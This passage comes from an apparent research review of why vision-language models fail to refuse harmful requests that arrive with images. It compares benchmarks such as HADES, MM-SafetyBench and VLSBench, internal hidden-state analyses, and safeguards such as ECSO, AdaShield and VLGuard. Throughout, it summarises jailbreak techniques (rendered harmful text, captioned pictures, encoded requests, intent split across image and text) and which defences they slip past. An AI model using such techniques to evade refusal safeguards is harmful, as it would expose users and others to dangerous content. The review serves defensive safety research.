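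Li and colleagues conclude in the HADES paper that the more of a model's weights developers change during image training, the less safety remains. They compared models whose language model was fully retrained, models fine-tuned with LoRA, and MiniGPT-4, whose language model stayed frozen. With a harmful photograph attached, the fully retrained LLaVA-1.5 had the highest attack success rate of these models and MiniGPT-4 the lowest.

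Most of this ranking could have other causes. LLaVA-1.5 started from Vicuna, which answered 28.9% of the requests harmfully before any image training, while both MiniGPT models started from Llama-2-Chat, which answered 0.1% harmfully. The two MiniGPT models share this language model but differ in their image data and in how they connect the image encoder to it. MiniGPT-4 also tends to describe an image instead of answering, which would keep its rate of harmful answers low. The fairest comparison is between the two versions of LLaVA-1.5. With the photograph, full retraining led to 40 more harmful answers out of 750 than LoRA did, a difference only slightly larger than chance would often produce.

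The bell-curve calculation used earlier for LLaVA-1.5 helps account for the different starting points. It gives the distance *s* that an image moves a model towards harmful answers, compared with text alone.

| Model | Language model weights changed | Text-only rate minus backbone rate | *s*, blank image | *s*, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | All | −2.8 points | 0.74 | 1.11 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (LoRA) | Small added set | −2.3 points | 0.67 | 0.95 |
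| MiniGPT-v2 | Small added set | +8.5 points | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| MiniGPT-4 | None | +2.7 points | 0.56 | 1.19 |

On this scale, the photograph moved the frozen model about as far as it moved the others. A picture can therefore weaken refusal even when image training has not changed the language model. The blank image moved the frozen model least, so fine-tuning may still contribute to the effect of simply having an image.

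If fine-tuning had eroded refusal in general, the damage should also appear with plain text, because the same weights process both kinds of input. LLaVA-1.5 shows no such damage, but MiniGPT-v2's text-only rate is 8.5 points above its backbone's, which is the best evidence for erosion in the HADES results. Part of that rise may have another cause, though. MiniGPT-4 went from one harmful answer to 21 even though its language model had not changed, so a difference in something like the prompt format must have had some effect.

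Fine-tuning could also weaken refusal only when an image is present, but this is hard to distinguish from the effect of missing safety examples. To separate the two effects, developers would have to train the same language model on the same images several times, varying only which weights they update.

### Hidden states that move towards compliance

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that an image moves a model's hidden states in a direction that makes harmful input look safer. They compared inputs containing an image with versions that replaced the image with a caption, so that both carried similar information.

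Zou and colleagues first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell safe inputs from unsafe ones using only the hidden state at the last token. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4, probes trained and tested on text were right about 90% of the time. Probes trained and tested on inputs with images were right about 65% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. When they applied the text probe to inputs with images, it labelled about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe.

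To measure the shift, they defined two vectors. The safety direction **s** runs from the average hidden state for harmful text to the average for harmless text. The image shift **m** is the difference between the states for one input with its image and with its caption:

$$\mathbf{s} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmless text}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful text}} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{m} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{image}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{caption}}$$

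The cosine between the two is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was above 0.7 for harmful inputs that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it did not. To correct the state, Zou and colleagues subtract only the part of **m** that lies along **s**:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_{\text{image}} - \frac{\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{s}}{\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{s}$$

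In two dimensions, if **s** is (1, 0) and the image moves the state by (3, 4), the correction removes (3, 0) and keeps (0, 4). The remaining (0, 4) can still carry information about what the image shows.

On the MM-SafetyBench questions, this correction lowered the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B from 69.3% to 39.7% with rendered text and from 45.4% to 38.0% with generated pictures. Changing the state along this direction therefore changes the model's behaviour. But both corrected rates are below the 49.2% for plain text, so the correction may also make the model more cautious in general, in addition to undoing the effect of an image.

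The uncorrected rates also fit poorly with the explanation that images in general make harmful input look safer. If that were true, generated pictures and rendered text should both have raised the attack success rate. Across five models, rendered text raised it by 19 to 25 points compared with plain text, but generated pictures changed it by between −4.7 and +2.6 points. Generated pictures may still have raised the rate for requests the models understood, with misread pictures hiding the increase in the average.

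The meaning of the safety direction is also uncertain. Models usually refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages reflects both how harmful an input seems to the model and whether the model is about to refuse. An image could move the state along this direction without making the request seem safer.

#### Restoring the text-only state

Liu and colleagues similarly expect inputs with images to produce hidden states unlike those for which the language model learned to refuse, because developers train the image encoder and the language model separately. In three models, a two-dimensional projection of the hidden states clearly separated inputs with images from text-only inputs. This separation does not show that the difference in hidden states affects refusal.

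To test for an effect, they estimated what a meaningless image does to the hidden state and reversed it. In the strongest form of the correction,

$$\mathbf{h}^* = \mathbf{h}_{\text{original}} + (\mathbf{h}_{\text{text}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{meaningless}})$$

With the difference computed separately for each request, the correction lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 61.5% to 3.2%.

This is strong evidence that the hidden state matters, but weaker evidence of what the image changed. If the original image and the meaningless one are both blank, their states cancel, leaving exactly the text-only state, and the model should refuse as it does without an image. Consistent with this, the correction lowered the unsafe rate with a blank image from 56.9% to 1.2%, close to the 1.9% for text alone.

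#### The audit of corrections

Yin and colleagues' audit found that subtracting the average effect of a harmless image usually restored more refusals than a random change did. They also compared this correction with three alternatives: a direction that separates refused from answered text prompts, the difference between the effects of attack images and harmless images, and a written instruction to ignore the image. They scored each on the refusals it restored and on the model's accuracy on ordinary questions. No correction was best on every model: subtracting the harmless-image effect did well on LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral-12B, the written instruction on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the attack-image difference on Qwen2-VL-2B. Yin and colleagues use the attack-image difference as a stand-in for Zou and colleagues' method, which differs in that it uses a direction computed from text.

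Image directions also differ between models. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B have hidden states of the same length, so a vector from one can be applied to the other. Their image directions were almost at right angles, and neither restored refusals when applied to the other model. Researchers therefore cannot measure a single "image direction" once and remove it from every model.

Within each model, the image direction overlapped with the direction computed from refused and answered text. The cosine averaged 0.35 and was positive at all 15 combinations of model and layer. Yin and colleagues read this as a shared movement from refusal towards compliance. The overlap is modest, since a cosine of 0.35 means one direction accounts for only about 12% (0.35²) of the other's squared length. The 15 results also come from just five models, so they are not all independent.

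Zhang and colleagues found that attaching an image increased refusals in ten of their 22 settings, which is evidence against a general shift towards "safe". In Qwen3-VL-8B, the change a blank image makes to the hidden state was enough on its own to raise refusals. Their attention-blocking tests also support the idea that images affect refusal through the model's internal states. The evidence for a shift is therefore good, but its direction depends on the model. Zou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues may have found only shifts towards compliance because they tested early open models, mostly from the LLaVA family.

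### Refusal that responds mainly to words

A model may also fail to refuse a picture simply because its refusal mechanism responds to words. In their study of safety neurons, Li and colleagues looked for this mechanism in ten models. A neuron here is a single number that the language model computes at one layer, and each model has around a million of them. The search had three steps:

- **Screening.** They compared harmful inputs that the model refused with harmless inputs that it answered, and kept the neurons that differed most, about 2,000 per model.
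- **Testing.** They took up to 500 of these and set each one to its average value for harmless inputs. They kept a neuron if this made the model clearly less likely to begin with a refusal phrase than the same change to 300 control neurons did.
- **Repeating.** Other neurons can take over when one stops working, so they held the confirmed neurons at their harmless values and searched again, for up to three rounds.

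The search for safety neurons used written requests in one run and harmful and harmless images in another, with the same neutral query accompanying every image. It found 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model, but only 0 to 9 visual ones.

Holding the text neurons at their harmless values lowered refusal of explicit harmful requests by 43 points on average, while doing the same to the visual neurons changed it by about 1 point. Some of the text neurons seem to affect how a refusal is worded more than whether the model refuses. On Qwen3.5-9B, for example, stock refusal phrases became much rarer, but the model still refused almost as often, according to the judge.

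Switching off the text neurons also lowered refusal when only a harmful picture conveyed the request, by 20 points on average. Switching off the visual neurons had no consistent effect. Pictures and words therefore seem to trigger part of the same refusal mechanism, though pictures may do so less reliably.

#### Five directions or fifty

Li and colleagues also looked for the directions in the hidden state, each combining many neurons, that best separate harmful from harmless inputs. They then removed the strongest of these directions, varying the number they removed. Removing about five text directions had nearly as much effect as removing 100, while the effect of removing visual directions kept growing up to 50. They conclude that text safety occupies a few directions and visual safety at least 50.

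The detailed results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B make this contrast less clear. The table gives changes in the refusal rate in percentage points, with random directions as a control.

| Directions removed | Text | Text, random | Visual | Visual, random | Visual beyond random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

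Removing one visual direction lowered refusal by 25 points more than removing a random direction, and removing 50 visual directions lowered it by 28 points more than removing 50 random ones. Most of the extra drop from removing more visual directions also appears with random directions. In this model, a single direction therefore produces nearly all of the effect specific to harmful images, so that effect looks more compact than diffuse. The effect also grew as more directions were removed in three other models, from 7 to 42 points in Qwen3-VL-2B, but those results have no random control.

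In Qwen2.5-VL, removing five directions lowered refusal of text requests by only 5 points, so those directions can't be the whole mechanism for refusing text. Removing five directions in GLM-4.1V lowered refusal by 48 points, which is better evidence for a compact text mechanism.

#### Why an unsuccessful search proves little

The search tests one neuron at a time, so it can miss a mechanism in which many neurons each contribute a little. This may have happened in Gemma-4-31B, where the visual search found no neurons. Switching off the model's 123 text neurons together still lowered refusal of harmful pictures by 26 points, so the search missed neurons that affect the refusal of pictures.

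The search also covered only the language model, and only at the last input token. It could have missed a compact mechanism in the image encoder, in the projection layer or in the way attention moves information between tokens. In GLM-4.1V there was almost nothing to find, because the model rarely refused the harmful images used.

Another limit is that one dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful images. In Qwen2.5-VL, a single visual neuron lowered refusal by 40 points on held-out images from that dataset but had no effect on images from elsewhere. The neuron may respond to some feature of that dataset, and a more varied set of images might reveal neurons that respond to harm more generally. Li and colleagues note that they do not use "diffuse" to mean absent.

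A refusal mechanism that responds only to words would explain only part of the evidence. It fits VISAFE-EVAL's finding that models refuse pictures less often than rendered requests. But in many models, refusal also changes when a photograph is attached to an explicit request, even though the words stay the same.

### Recognising the harm and answering anyway

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, who introduced mismatched generalization, also described a second way for safety training to fail. Training to follow instructions can compete with training to refuse, and a prompt can make the first outweigh the second. A picture might have the same effect once the model has interpreted what it shows.

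*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* develops a version of this called "recognize-but-fail-to-refuse". Its researchers object that the evidence for distorted perception comes from masked requests, where a model might miss the harm just because the wording changed or the picture was unclear. They used explicit requests instead and sorted the inputs into harmless, harmful but refused, and harmful but answered.

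In three open models, the hidden states for harmless inputs, refused harmful requests and answered harmful requests were clearly separate. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, one axis divided harmful inputs from harmless ones and another divided refusals from answers. This separation suggests that the image did not make harmful requests look harmless to the model, since the answered requests should then have been close to the harmless inputs. Many harmful answers also contained safety warnings.

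This is reasonable evidence against a complete failure to detect the harm, but it doesn't show that the model judged the requests correctly. The harmful words in an explicit request could separate the groups on their own, however the model interprets them. The researchers also identified the warnings with a keyword list, and a model may attach a stock warning to any sensitive subject. A stronger test would measure how harmful the model judges the same request to be with and without an image, using a signal that is independent of refusal.

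The paper also defines a jailbreak direction, which runs from the average state for refused requests to the average for answered ones. Images moved answered requests further along this direction than refused ones. Some of that difference follows from the definition, but a direction computed from HADES data also worked on MM-SafetyBench and on other attacks, which is stronger evidence. As the researchers reduced the noise covering a set of harmful pictures, both the movement along this direction and the attack success rate rose. A less noisy picture is both easier to understand and more visibly harmful, so either property could be responsible.

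If instruction following competes with refusal, models that refuse weakly should give more harmful answers when the request is easier to understand. This fits the results in MM-SafetyBench++, where attack success rose with the clearer generated pictures. Models that refuse firmly should instead refuse more often when they understand the request better, which fits the high refusal rates for plain rendered requests in VISAFE-EVAL.

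### How the explanations fit together

Several of these explanations describe different stages of one process. Training on image data with few safety examples could shift the model's hidden state when it processes a particular request, and competition between refusal and instruction following could then determine its response.

Distorted perception and "recognize-but-fail-to-refuse" may apply to different inputs, though they conflict if they describe the same one. When only the picture conveys the harm, the model may not represent the request as harmful. When the text states the harm, the model probably does represent the request as harmful, and the image affects whether it refuses. The probe results fit this division, since harmful and harmless inputs were hard to separate in Zou and colleagues' data but easy when the requests were explicit.

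| Finding | Best-supported explanation | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A blank image makes some models stricter and others looser | A hidden-state shift whose direction depends on training | Which part of the training sets the direction |
| A relevant picture beside an explicit request weakens refusal more than an unrelated one in some models | Competition with instruction following | Whether relevance, clarity or harmfulness tips the balance |
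| Models of 2023 answered rendered phrases far more often than generated pictures | Competition with instruction following, once the model could read the phrase | How often the models misread the pictures |
| FigStep worked with a reworded request but not with a plain rendered question | Competition with instruction following | Whether the plain question led to refusals or misreadings |
| Newer models refuse plain rendered requests almost as often as typed ones | Refusal that responds to words, including words in images | Why some models still refuse rendered text less often |
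| With a neutral query, newer models refuse pictures less often than rendered requests | Refusal that responds mainly to words | How many of the pictures were simply ambiguous |

Fine-tuning may erode a model's refusals overall, as it seems to have done in MiniGPT-v2. But this erosion can't by itself explain why a model with the same weights refuses a request in text and answers it when a picture is involved, so it isn't the best explanation for any of these findings.

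## What safeguards change, and for which inputs

A safeguard can act on the written prompt, the image, the model's weights or the finished answer. When a change at one of these points restores refusal, it suggests where refusal had failed, but only if the model still answers harmless requests. A safeguard that made the model refuse everything would also reduce the attack success rate to zero.

### Safety instructions and answer checks

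In the MM-SafetyBench paper, Liu and colleagues placed a short instruction before each question, telling the model to refuse unsafe requests and explain why. On a test set of 168 questions, each with a picture and caption, the instruction cut the rate of successful attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 77.33% to 15.68%.

MLLM-Protector leaves the prompt unchanged. A trained classifier checks the model's answer, and a second model rewrites it if the classifier labels it harmful. This lowered the attack success rate from 72.14% to 26.11%, but on the full set of 1,680 questions, so the two safeguards' results are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues also tested the instruction on the full set. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, and the first two rows are averages across scenarios.

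| Scenarios | No safeguard | MLLM-Protector | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clearly harmful | 55.6 | 12.6 | 5.1 |
| Other five | 98.6 | 47.8 | 36.3 |
| All 13 | 72.14 | 26.11 | 17.08 |

The instruction did better overall than the detector, MLLM-Protector, partly because of how the benchmark defines a safe answer. The benchmark counts ordinary financial advice as unsafe if it lacks a disclaimer, but a detector of harmful content is unlikely to flag such advice. With MLLM-Protector in place, 78% of the financial advice answers still counted as unsafe. In the eight harmful scenarios, about half of the gap comes from pornography, where 42.2% of answers counted as unsafe with the detector and 11.9% with the instruction.

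The instruction changes no weights and adds no information about the image. Unless LLaVA-1.5 began to refuse nearly everything, it must have been able to read most of the captions and connect them with refusal, though it rarely did so without the reminder. This fits the explanation that a model can recognise harm and answer anyway. But some of the effect was probably general caution, because the 5.1% in the harmful scenarios is less than half the 11.4% for the same questions in plain text without the instruction. Liu and colleagues did not try the instruction on harmless requests, so their results don't show how much more cautious the model became.

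The answer check provides less evidence about the cause. The answer is text whether the request came as text or as a picture, so the classifier can catch a harmful answer even if the vision-language model never recognised the harm.

Liu and colleagues found that the instruction helped other models less, which they attribute to those models being worse at following instructions. Some of those models also gave fewer harmful answers without the instruction, so there were fewer to prevent. Weng and colleagues later tested AdaShield, another written safety instruction, and found large effects on all six of their open models. Its fixed version lowered the average attack success rate from 25.1% to 3.1% for FigStep's rendered text, and from 22.2% to 3.5% for pictures with captions. No model's rate stayed above 7% in either test.

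A version of AdaShield that uses a language model to refine the instruction did slightly better still, but it made LLaVA-1.5 much less useful for ordinary image questions. LLaVA-1.5's score on MM-Vet, a test of such questions, fell from 0.306 to 0.152, while the score of the closely related LLaVA-1.6 rose from 0.305 to 0.372.

### Turning the image into text

If refusal responds mainly to words, putting the image into words should restore it. Gou and colleagues built a safeguard on this idea and called it ECSO, short for "Eyes Closed, Safety On". It uses only the model itself, in four steps:

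1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. The model judges whether its own answer is harmful. If not, the user receives that answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model writes a description of the image that covers whatever the question asks about.
4. The model answers again from the question and the description, without the image. The prompt for this step also tells it to be harmless and ethical.

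The second step relies on the models' existing ability to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Gou and colleagues collected 500 safe and 500 unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B and asked five models to classify them as safe or unsafe. LLaVA-1.5-7B and ShareGPT4V-7B were right more than 95% of the time, and including the image made little difference. A model can often recognise that an answer it has just given is harmful, though judging a finished answer is easier than noticing the harm in a picture before answering.

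The table gives attack success rates (%) against LLaVA-1.5-7B in the eight harmful scenarios of MM-SafetyBench, converted as before from the shares of harmless responses.

| Input | Without ECSO | With ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 18.1 | Not applicable |
| Picture | 15.0 | 4.6 |
| Rendered text | 51.9 | 9.7 |
| Picture with caption | 51.2 | 13.6 |

Rendered text improved the most because it had the highest rate to start with. The smaller change for pictures is harder to interpret, because when LLaVA-1.5 misreads a picture and gives a harmless, off-topic answer, it passes the self-check and the later steps never run. The 4.6% therefore does not mean that the model recognised the harm in the other 95.4% of cases.

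All three rates with ECSO are below the 18.1% for plain text. If the method had only restored the language model's existing refusals of text requests, the rates should have been near 18.1%. Gou and colleagues credit the further drop to the instruction to be harmless and ethical.

Gou and colleagues also tested whether removing the image mattered, by leaving it in for the final answer. On VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful written requests paired with harmless pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmless responses 91.8% of the time without the image and 85.6% with it. The rate was about 20.5% before the method was applied, so roughly 65 of the full method's 71.3-point gain remained when the image was left in. Most of the improvement on VLSafe must therefore come from the self-check, the description and the added instruction. Leaving the image in lowered the rate more on MM-SafetyBench's pictures with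 captions, where the harmful content is in the image, but the paper shows those rates only in a chart.

ECSO rarely interfered with ordinary questions. On three standard tests of ability, the five models wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of their own answers, and their scores hardly changed. A false alarm does little harm, because the user still gets a second answer. The questions in these tests do not sound risky, though, so they are an easy check for excess caution.

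### Safety training with images

Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests that come with images. These experiments most often use VLGuard, the dataset from Zong and colleagues that distinguishes the Mixed version of LLaVA-1.5 from the Clean one. *VLSBench* compared training on VLGuard with training on a text-only set of the same size. Both sets had about 2,000 safety examples and 1,000 ordinary ones, but the text-only set used written questions from another dataset, with safe answers from Llama 3.

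GPT-4o-mini judged the results on MM-SafetyBench. The table gives attack success rates across all 13 scenarios as percentages, again converted from the shares of safe responses.

| Model | Safety training | Text only | Picture | Rendered text | Picture with caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None added | 53.8 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 79.9 |
| | Text | 32.6 | 32.9 | 37.6 | 47.2 |
| | Images | 25.1 | 10.8 | 4.8 | 9.1 |
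| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None added | 47.0 | 55.5 | 79.6 | 79.0 |
| | Text | 28.3 | 35.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |
| | Images | 24.3 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None added | 38.2 | 50.5 | 72.2 | 77.1 |
| | Text | 28.9 | 19.7 | 25.6 | 24.7 |
| | Images | 3.0 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 6.7 |

Text-only training lowered the success rates of harmful requests sent as pictures or rendered text in all three models, so refusals learned from text extend to images. Image training extended them much further. Rendered text had been more successful than pictures before training, but after image training pictures succeeded slightly more often in all three models.

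After image training, both LLaVA models gave harmful answers to plain text far more often than to any input with an image, although plain text had been the safest form before training. The training may have made the models more likely to refuse any input with an image, not only those where the image conveys harm. Consistent with this, attaching a blank image made the Mixed version of LLaVA-1.5 stricter. *VLSBench* mentions another possibility. Most MM-SafetyBench questions refer to the image in a similar phrase that never occurs in the text-only training data, so part of the advantage of image training could come from familiarity with that format. Neither explanation accounts for Qwen2-VL, which learned to refuse plain text as well.

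The benefit also depends on the model and the training procedure. Weng and colleagues found that VLGuard cut LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate to zero for both FigStep and pictures with captions. On Qwen-VL, the rate fell only from 42% to 33% for FigStep and from 27% to 25% for pictures with captions. They trained for one pass through the data, while *VLSBench* trained the newer Qwen2-VL for three. Either the newer model or the extra passes could explain Qwen2-VL's better result.

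#### The cost in harmless requests

A model can score well on harmful requests and still be too cautious with harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the Mixed version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 72% of harmless requests that sounded risky when a blank image was attached. Ding and colleagues traced similar over-refusal to VLGuard's stock refusals. They proposed training on requests with several images and on answers that reason about safety, so that the model learns from more than a fixed phrase.

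Safeguards lowered scores on ordinary tasks in some experiments but barely changed them in others. In the *VLSBench* experiments, Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score fell from 53.8 to 30.3 after training on VLGuard and to 46.5 after text-only training. Its scores on two other ability tests fell by only 3 to 7 points with VLGuard. Weng and colleagues found almost no change in MM-Vet scores for LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen-VL. These scores do not separate refusals from wrong or overly short answers, and the test questions are seldom close to what a cautious model would refuse, so the tests are a poor substitute for the kind of harmless request that Zhang and colleagues used.

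Replacing the training answers may make a model safer. Gou and colleagues kept VLGuard's images and questions but substituted answers generated with ECSO. LLaVA-1.5-7B was safer on pictures with captions when trained on the new answers than when trained on the originals. They reported this result only in a chart and did not count refusals of harmless requests.

### VLSBench and harm revealed in the text

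Text-only training had looked about as good as image training on several other benchmarks. *VLSBench* attributes this to visual safety information leakage, which means that the text already reveals the harm in the image. In the harmless example, "Explain how to fold a paper crane" reveals what the picture shows, while "How do I make one of these?" does not. In this report's terms, a benchmark with leakage consists of explicit requests, all of which a model can refuse without looking at the image.

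To measure leakage, the researchers had a judge *J* label each pair of text *T* and image *I*, and then the text alone. A harmful pair leaks if

$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled nearly every harmful image-text pair in four benchmarks harmful from the text alone as well. In VLSafe, for example, it labelled 91.35% of the pairs harmful, and 91.08% harmful both as a pair and as text alone. The gap between these two percentages was under 1 point in every benchmark. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap ranged from 0 to 5 points.

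The smaller gaps are weak evidence by themselves. In a separate check on VLSBench, Llama Guard 3 Vision detected 5 of 100 unsafe responses. If a judge misses harm carried by images, nearly all the harm it detects will come from the text. GPT-4o is a better judge, and its results still show that most of the harm was in the text. The test of FigStep's questions also doesn't represent the FigStep attack, because the typed text in the test repeated the harmful request, while the attack pairs the image with a neutral prompt.

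#### How the researchers built the pairs

The researchers then built a benchmark without leakage. GPT-4o wrote harmful questions and image descriptions from a list of sensitive objects and risky situations, and Qwen2-VL-72B wrote further questions about existing images. GPT-4o rewrote every question to remove the signs of harm while keeping its meaning. Stable Diffusion 3.5 made pictures from the descriptions, with up to three rounds of correction when a picture did not match. GPT-4o and human reviewers then removed mismatched or harmless pairs of questions and pictures.

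The final version of *VLSBench* has 2,241 image-question pairs in six categories, including violence, self-harm and privacy. The preprint put the total at about 2,400, although its category counts also add up to 2,241. Some images show weapons or drugs, while others show everyday scenes that become risky only in combination with the question.

The table gives the percentage of safe responses. Llama Guard 3 judged the first three benchmarks. For the last column, GPT-4o sorted responses into refusals, answers with a suitable warning, and unsafe answers, and the first two count as safe. Because the judges differ, the fair comparison is between figures in the same column. The JailBreakV figures average the results for its plain requests and its jailbreak prompts.

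| Model | Safety training | JailBreakV | FigStep questions | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None added | 51.1 | 50.6 | 25.3 | 6.6 |
| | Text | 95.7 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 14.0 |
| | Images | 82.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None added | 88.6 | 87.2 | 77.5 | 13.8 |
| | Text | 98.9 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 67.4 |
| | Images | 99.8 | 100 | 99.2 | 78.4 |

On the first three benchmarks, text-only training matched image training and sometimes beat it. On VLSBench, image training led by 7 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 13 for the larger LLaVA-1.5, and 11 for Qwen2-VL. In a cleaner comparison, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe responses 27.0% of the time after training on 30,000 preferred and rejected answers with the accompanying images, and 14.0% of the time after training on the same answers without them.

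Text-only training achieved more on Qwen2-VL than the ranking suggests. It raised the share of safe responses by 54 percentage points. That was 83% of the gain from image training, compared with 50% and 31% on the two LLaVA models. Qwen2-VL interprets images better, so a model may need to understand a picture before it can apply what it learned from text.

The large effect of a written reminder fits this reading. On 500 of the pairs, the MM-SafetyBench instruction raised the share of safe responses from 6.6% to 36.2% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 13.8% to 56.0% on Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL could apparently find a risk in many of the images once told to look for one.

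VLSBench has no matching set of harmless pairs, so a model that added a warning to every answer about an image would score 100%. Many of the questions also have innocent readings, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has noticed a danger or is just overly suspicious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94.7%, compared with 49.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 21.4% for GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that a filter in front of Claude explains its score, but 79 of its 95 points came from warnings, and a filter would be more likely to produce refusals.

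#### When a description doesn't restore refusal

VLSBench also provides a harder test of turning images into text. On 200 pairs, the researchers either replaced the image with a short description by GPT-4o or removed it. The table gives the percentage of safe responses. The last two models are language models that take no images.

| Model | Image | Description | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 16.0 | 22.5 | 29.5 |
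| InternVL2.5-8B | 17.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Not applicable | 22.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Not applicable | 33.5 | 20.5 |

The researchers conclude that models are safer with descriptions than with images, but InternVL2.5 did slightly worse with descriptions, and Qwen2-VL's gain could be due to chance. Qwen2-VL scored best when given no information about the image. It couldn't have detected the danger without that information, so the judge may have counted replies about a missing image as refusals.

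Even with the scene described in words, the two language models gave safe responses only 22% and 33.5% of the time. The short descriptions may have left out some of the danger, but the result still suggests that much of the failure on VLSBench has nothing to do with vision. ECSO works on MM-SafetyBench because the description restores a phrase that language models have learned to refuse. There may be no such phrase when the harm has to be inferred from two innocent-looking pieces of text.

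### Safeguards on a newer model

Jia and colleagues' December 2025 benchmark tested GPT-4o with 13 safeguards, all of which act outside the model's weights. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for six conditions and three attacks. The attacks are FigStep; HIMRD, which splits the harmful intent between the image and the text; and MML, which disguises the request by encoding it.

| Safeguard | How it works | FigStep | HIMRD | MML |
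|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.67 | 12.87 | 56.60 |
| AdaShield, fixed version | Adds a safety instruction | 1.27 | 1.40 | 37.93 |
| ECSO | Answers again from a description | 8.27 | 5.67 | 27.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Classifies the input | 9.40 | 1.27 | 55.67 |
| QGuard | Classifies the input | 2.60 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| MLLM-Protector | Checks and rewrites the answer | 4.60 | 3.73 | 0.27 |

ECSO hardly changed GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers to rendered text, although it cut LLaVA-1.5's by more than 40 points on MM-SafetyBench. GPT-4o reads such text well and already resists most of these requests, so putting the words into a description adds little. GPT-4o may also fail to flag the remaining harmful answers when it checks itself. The safety instruction worked much better on FigStep, which suggests that GPT-4o could recognise most of the remaining requests as harmful but needed stronger prompting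 to refuse them.

The instruction was much weaker against MML, where the harm isn't apparent until the model decodes the request. MLLM-Protector did best against this attack, the instruction's worst case, because it acts only after the model has answered. MLLM-Protector lowered the rate only from 23.00% to 14.87% against CS-DJ, an attack that surrounds the request with distracting images, and QGuard lowered it only to 18.67%.

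Jia and colleagues also tested two safeguards that act inside LLaVA-1.5. VLGuard training cut FigStep's success rate from 15.47% to zero and HIMRD's from 20.20% to 1.20%. CoCa compares the model's next-word scores with and without a written set of safety principles, then shifts the model's choices towards those the principles favour. It cut FigStep's rate to zero and HIMRD's to 0.33%.

These results cover rendered text better than pictures. Jia and colleagues ran the picture-based attacks from MM-SafetyBench and HADES on unprotected models but didn't test safeguards against them. HIMRD is the closest to these attacks because its images carry part of the harm. An instruction, an input classifier and image-based training each stopped most HIMRD attacks. For pictures that replace the key phrase, the best direct evidence still comes from LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, where VLGuard training reduced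 the attack success rate to about 10%. The GPT-4o comparison also doesn't report how often harmless requests were refused, so it doesn't establish which of these safeguards a developer could use without turning away ordinary users.
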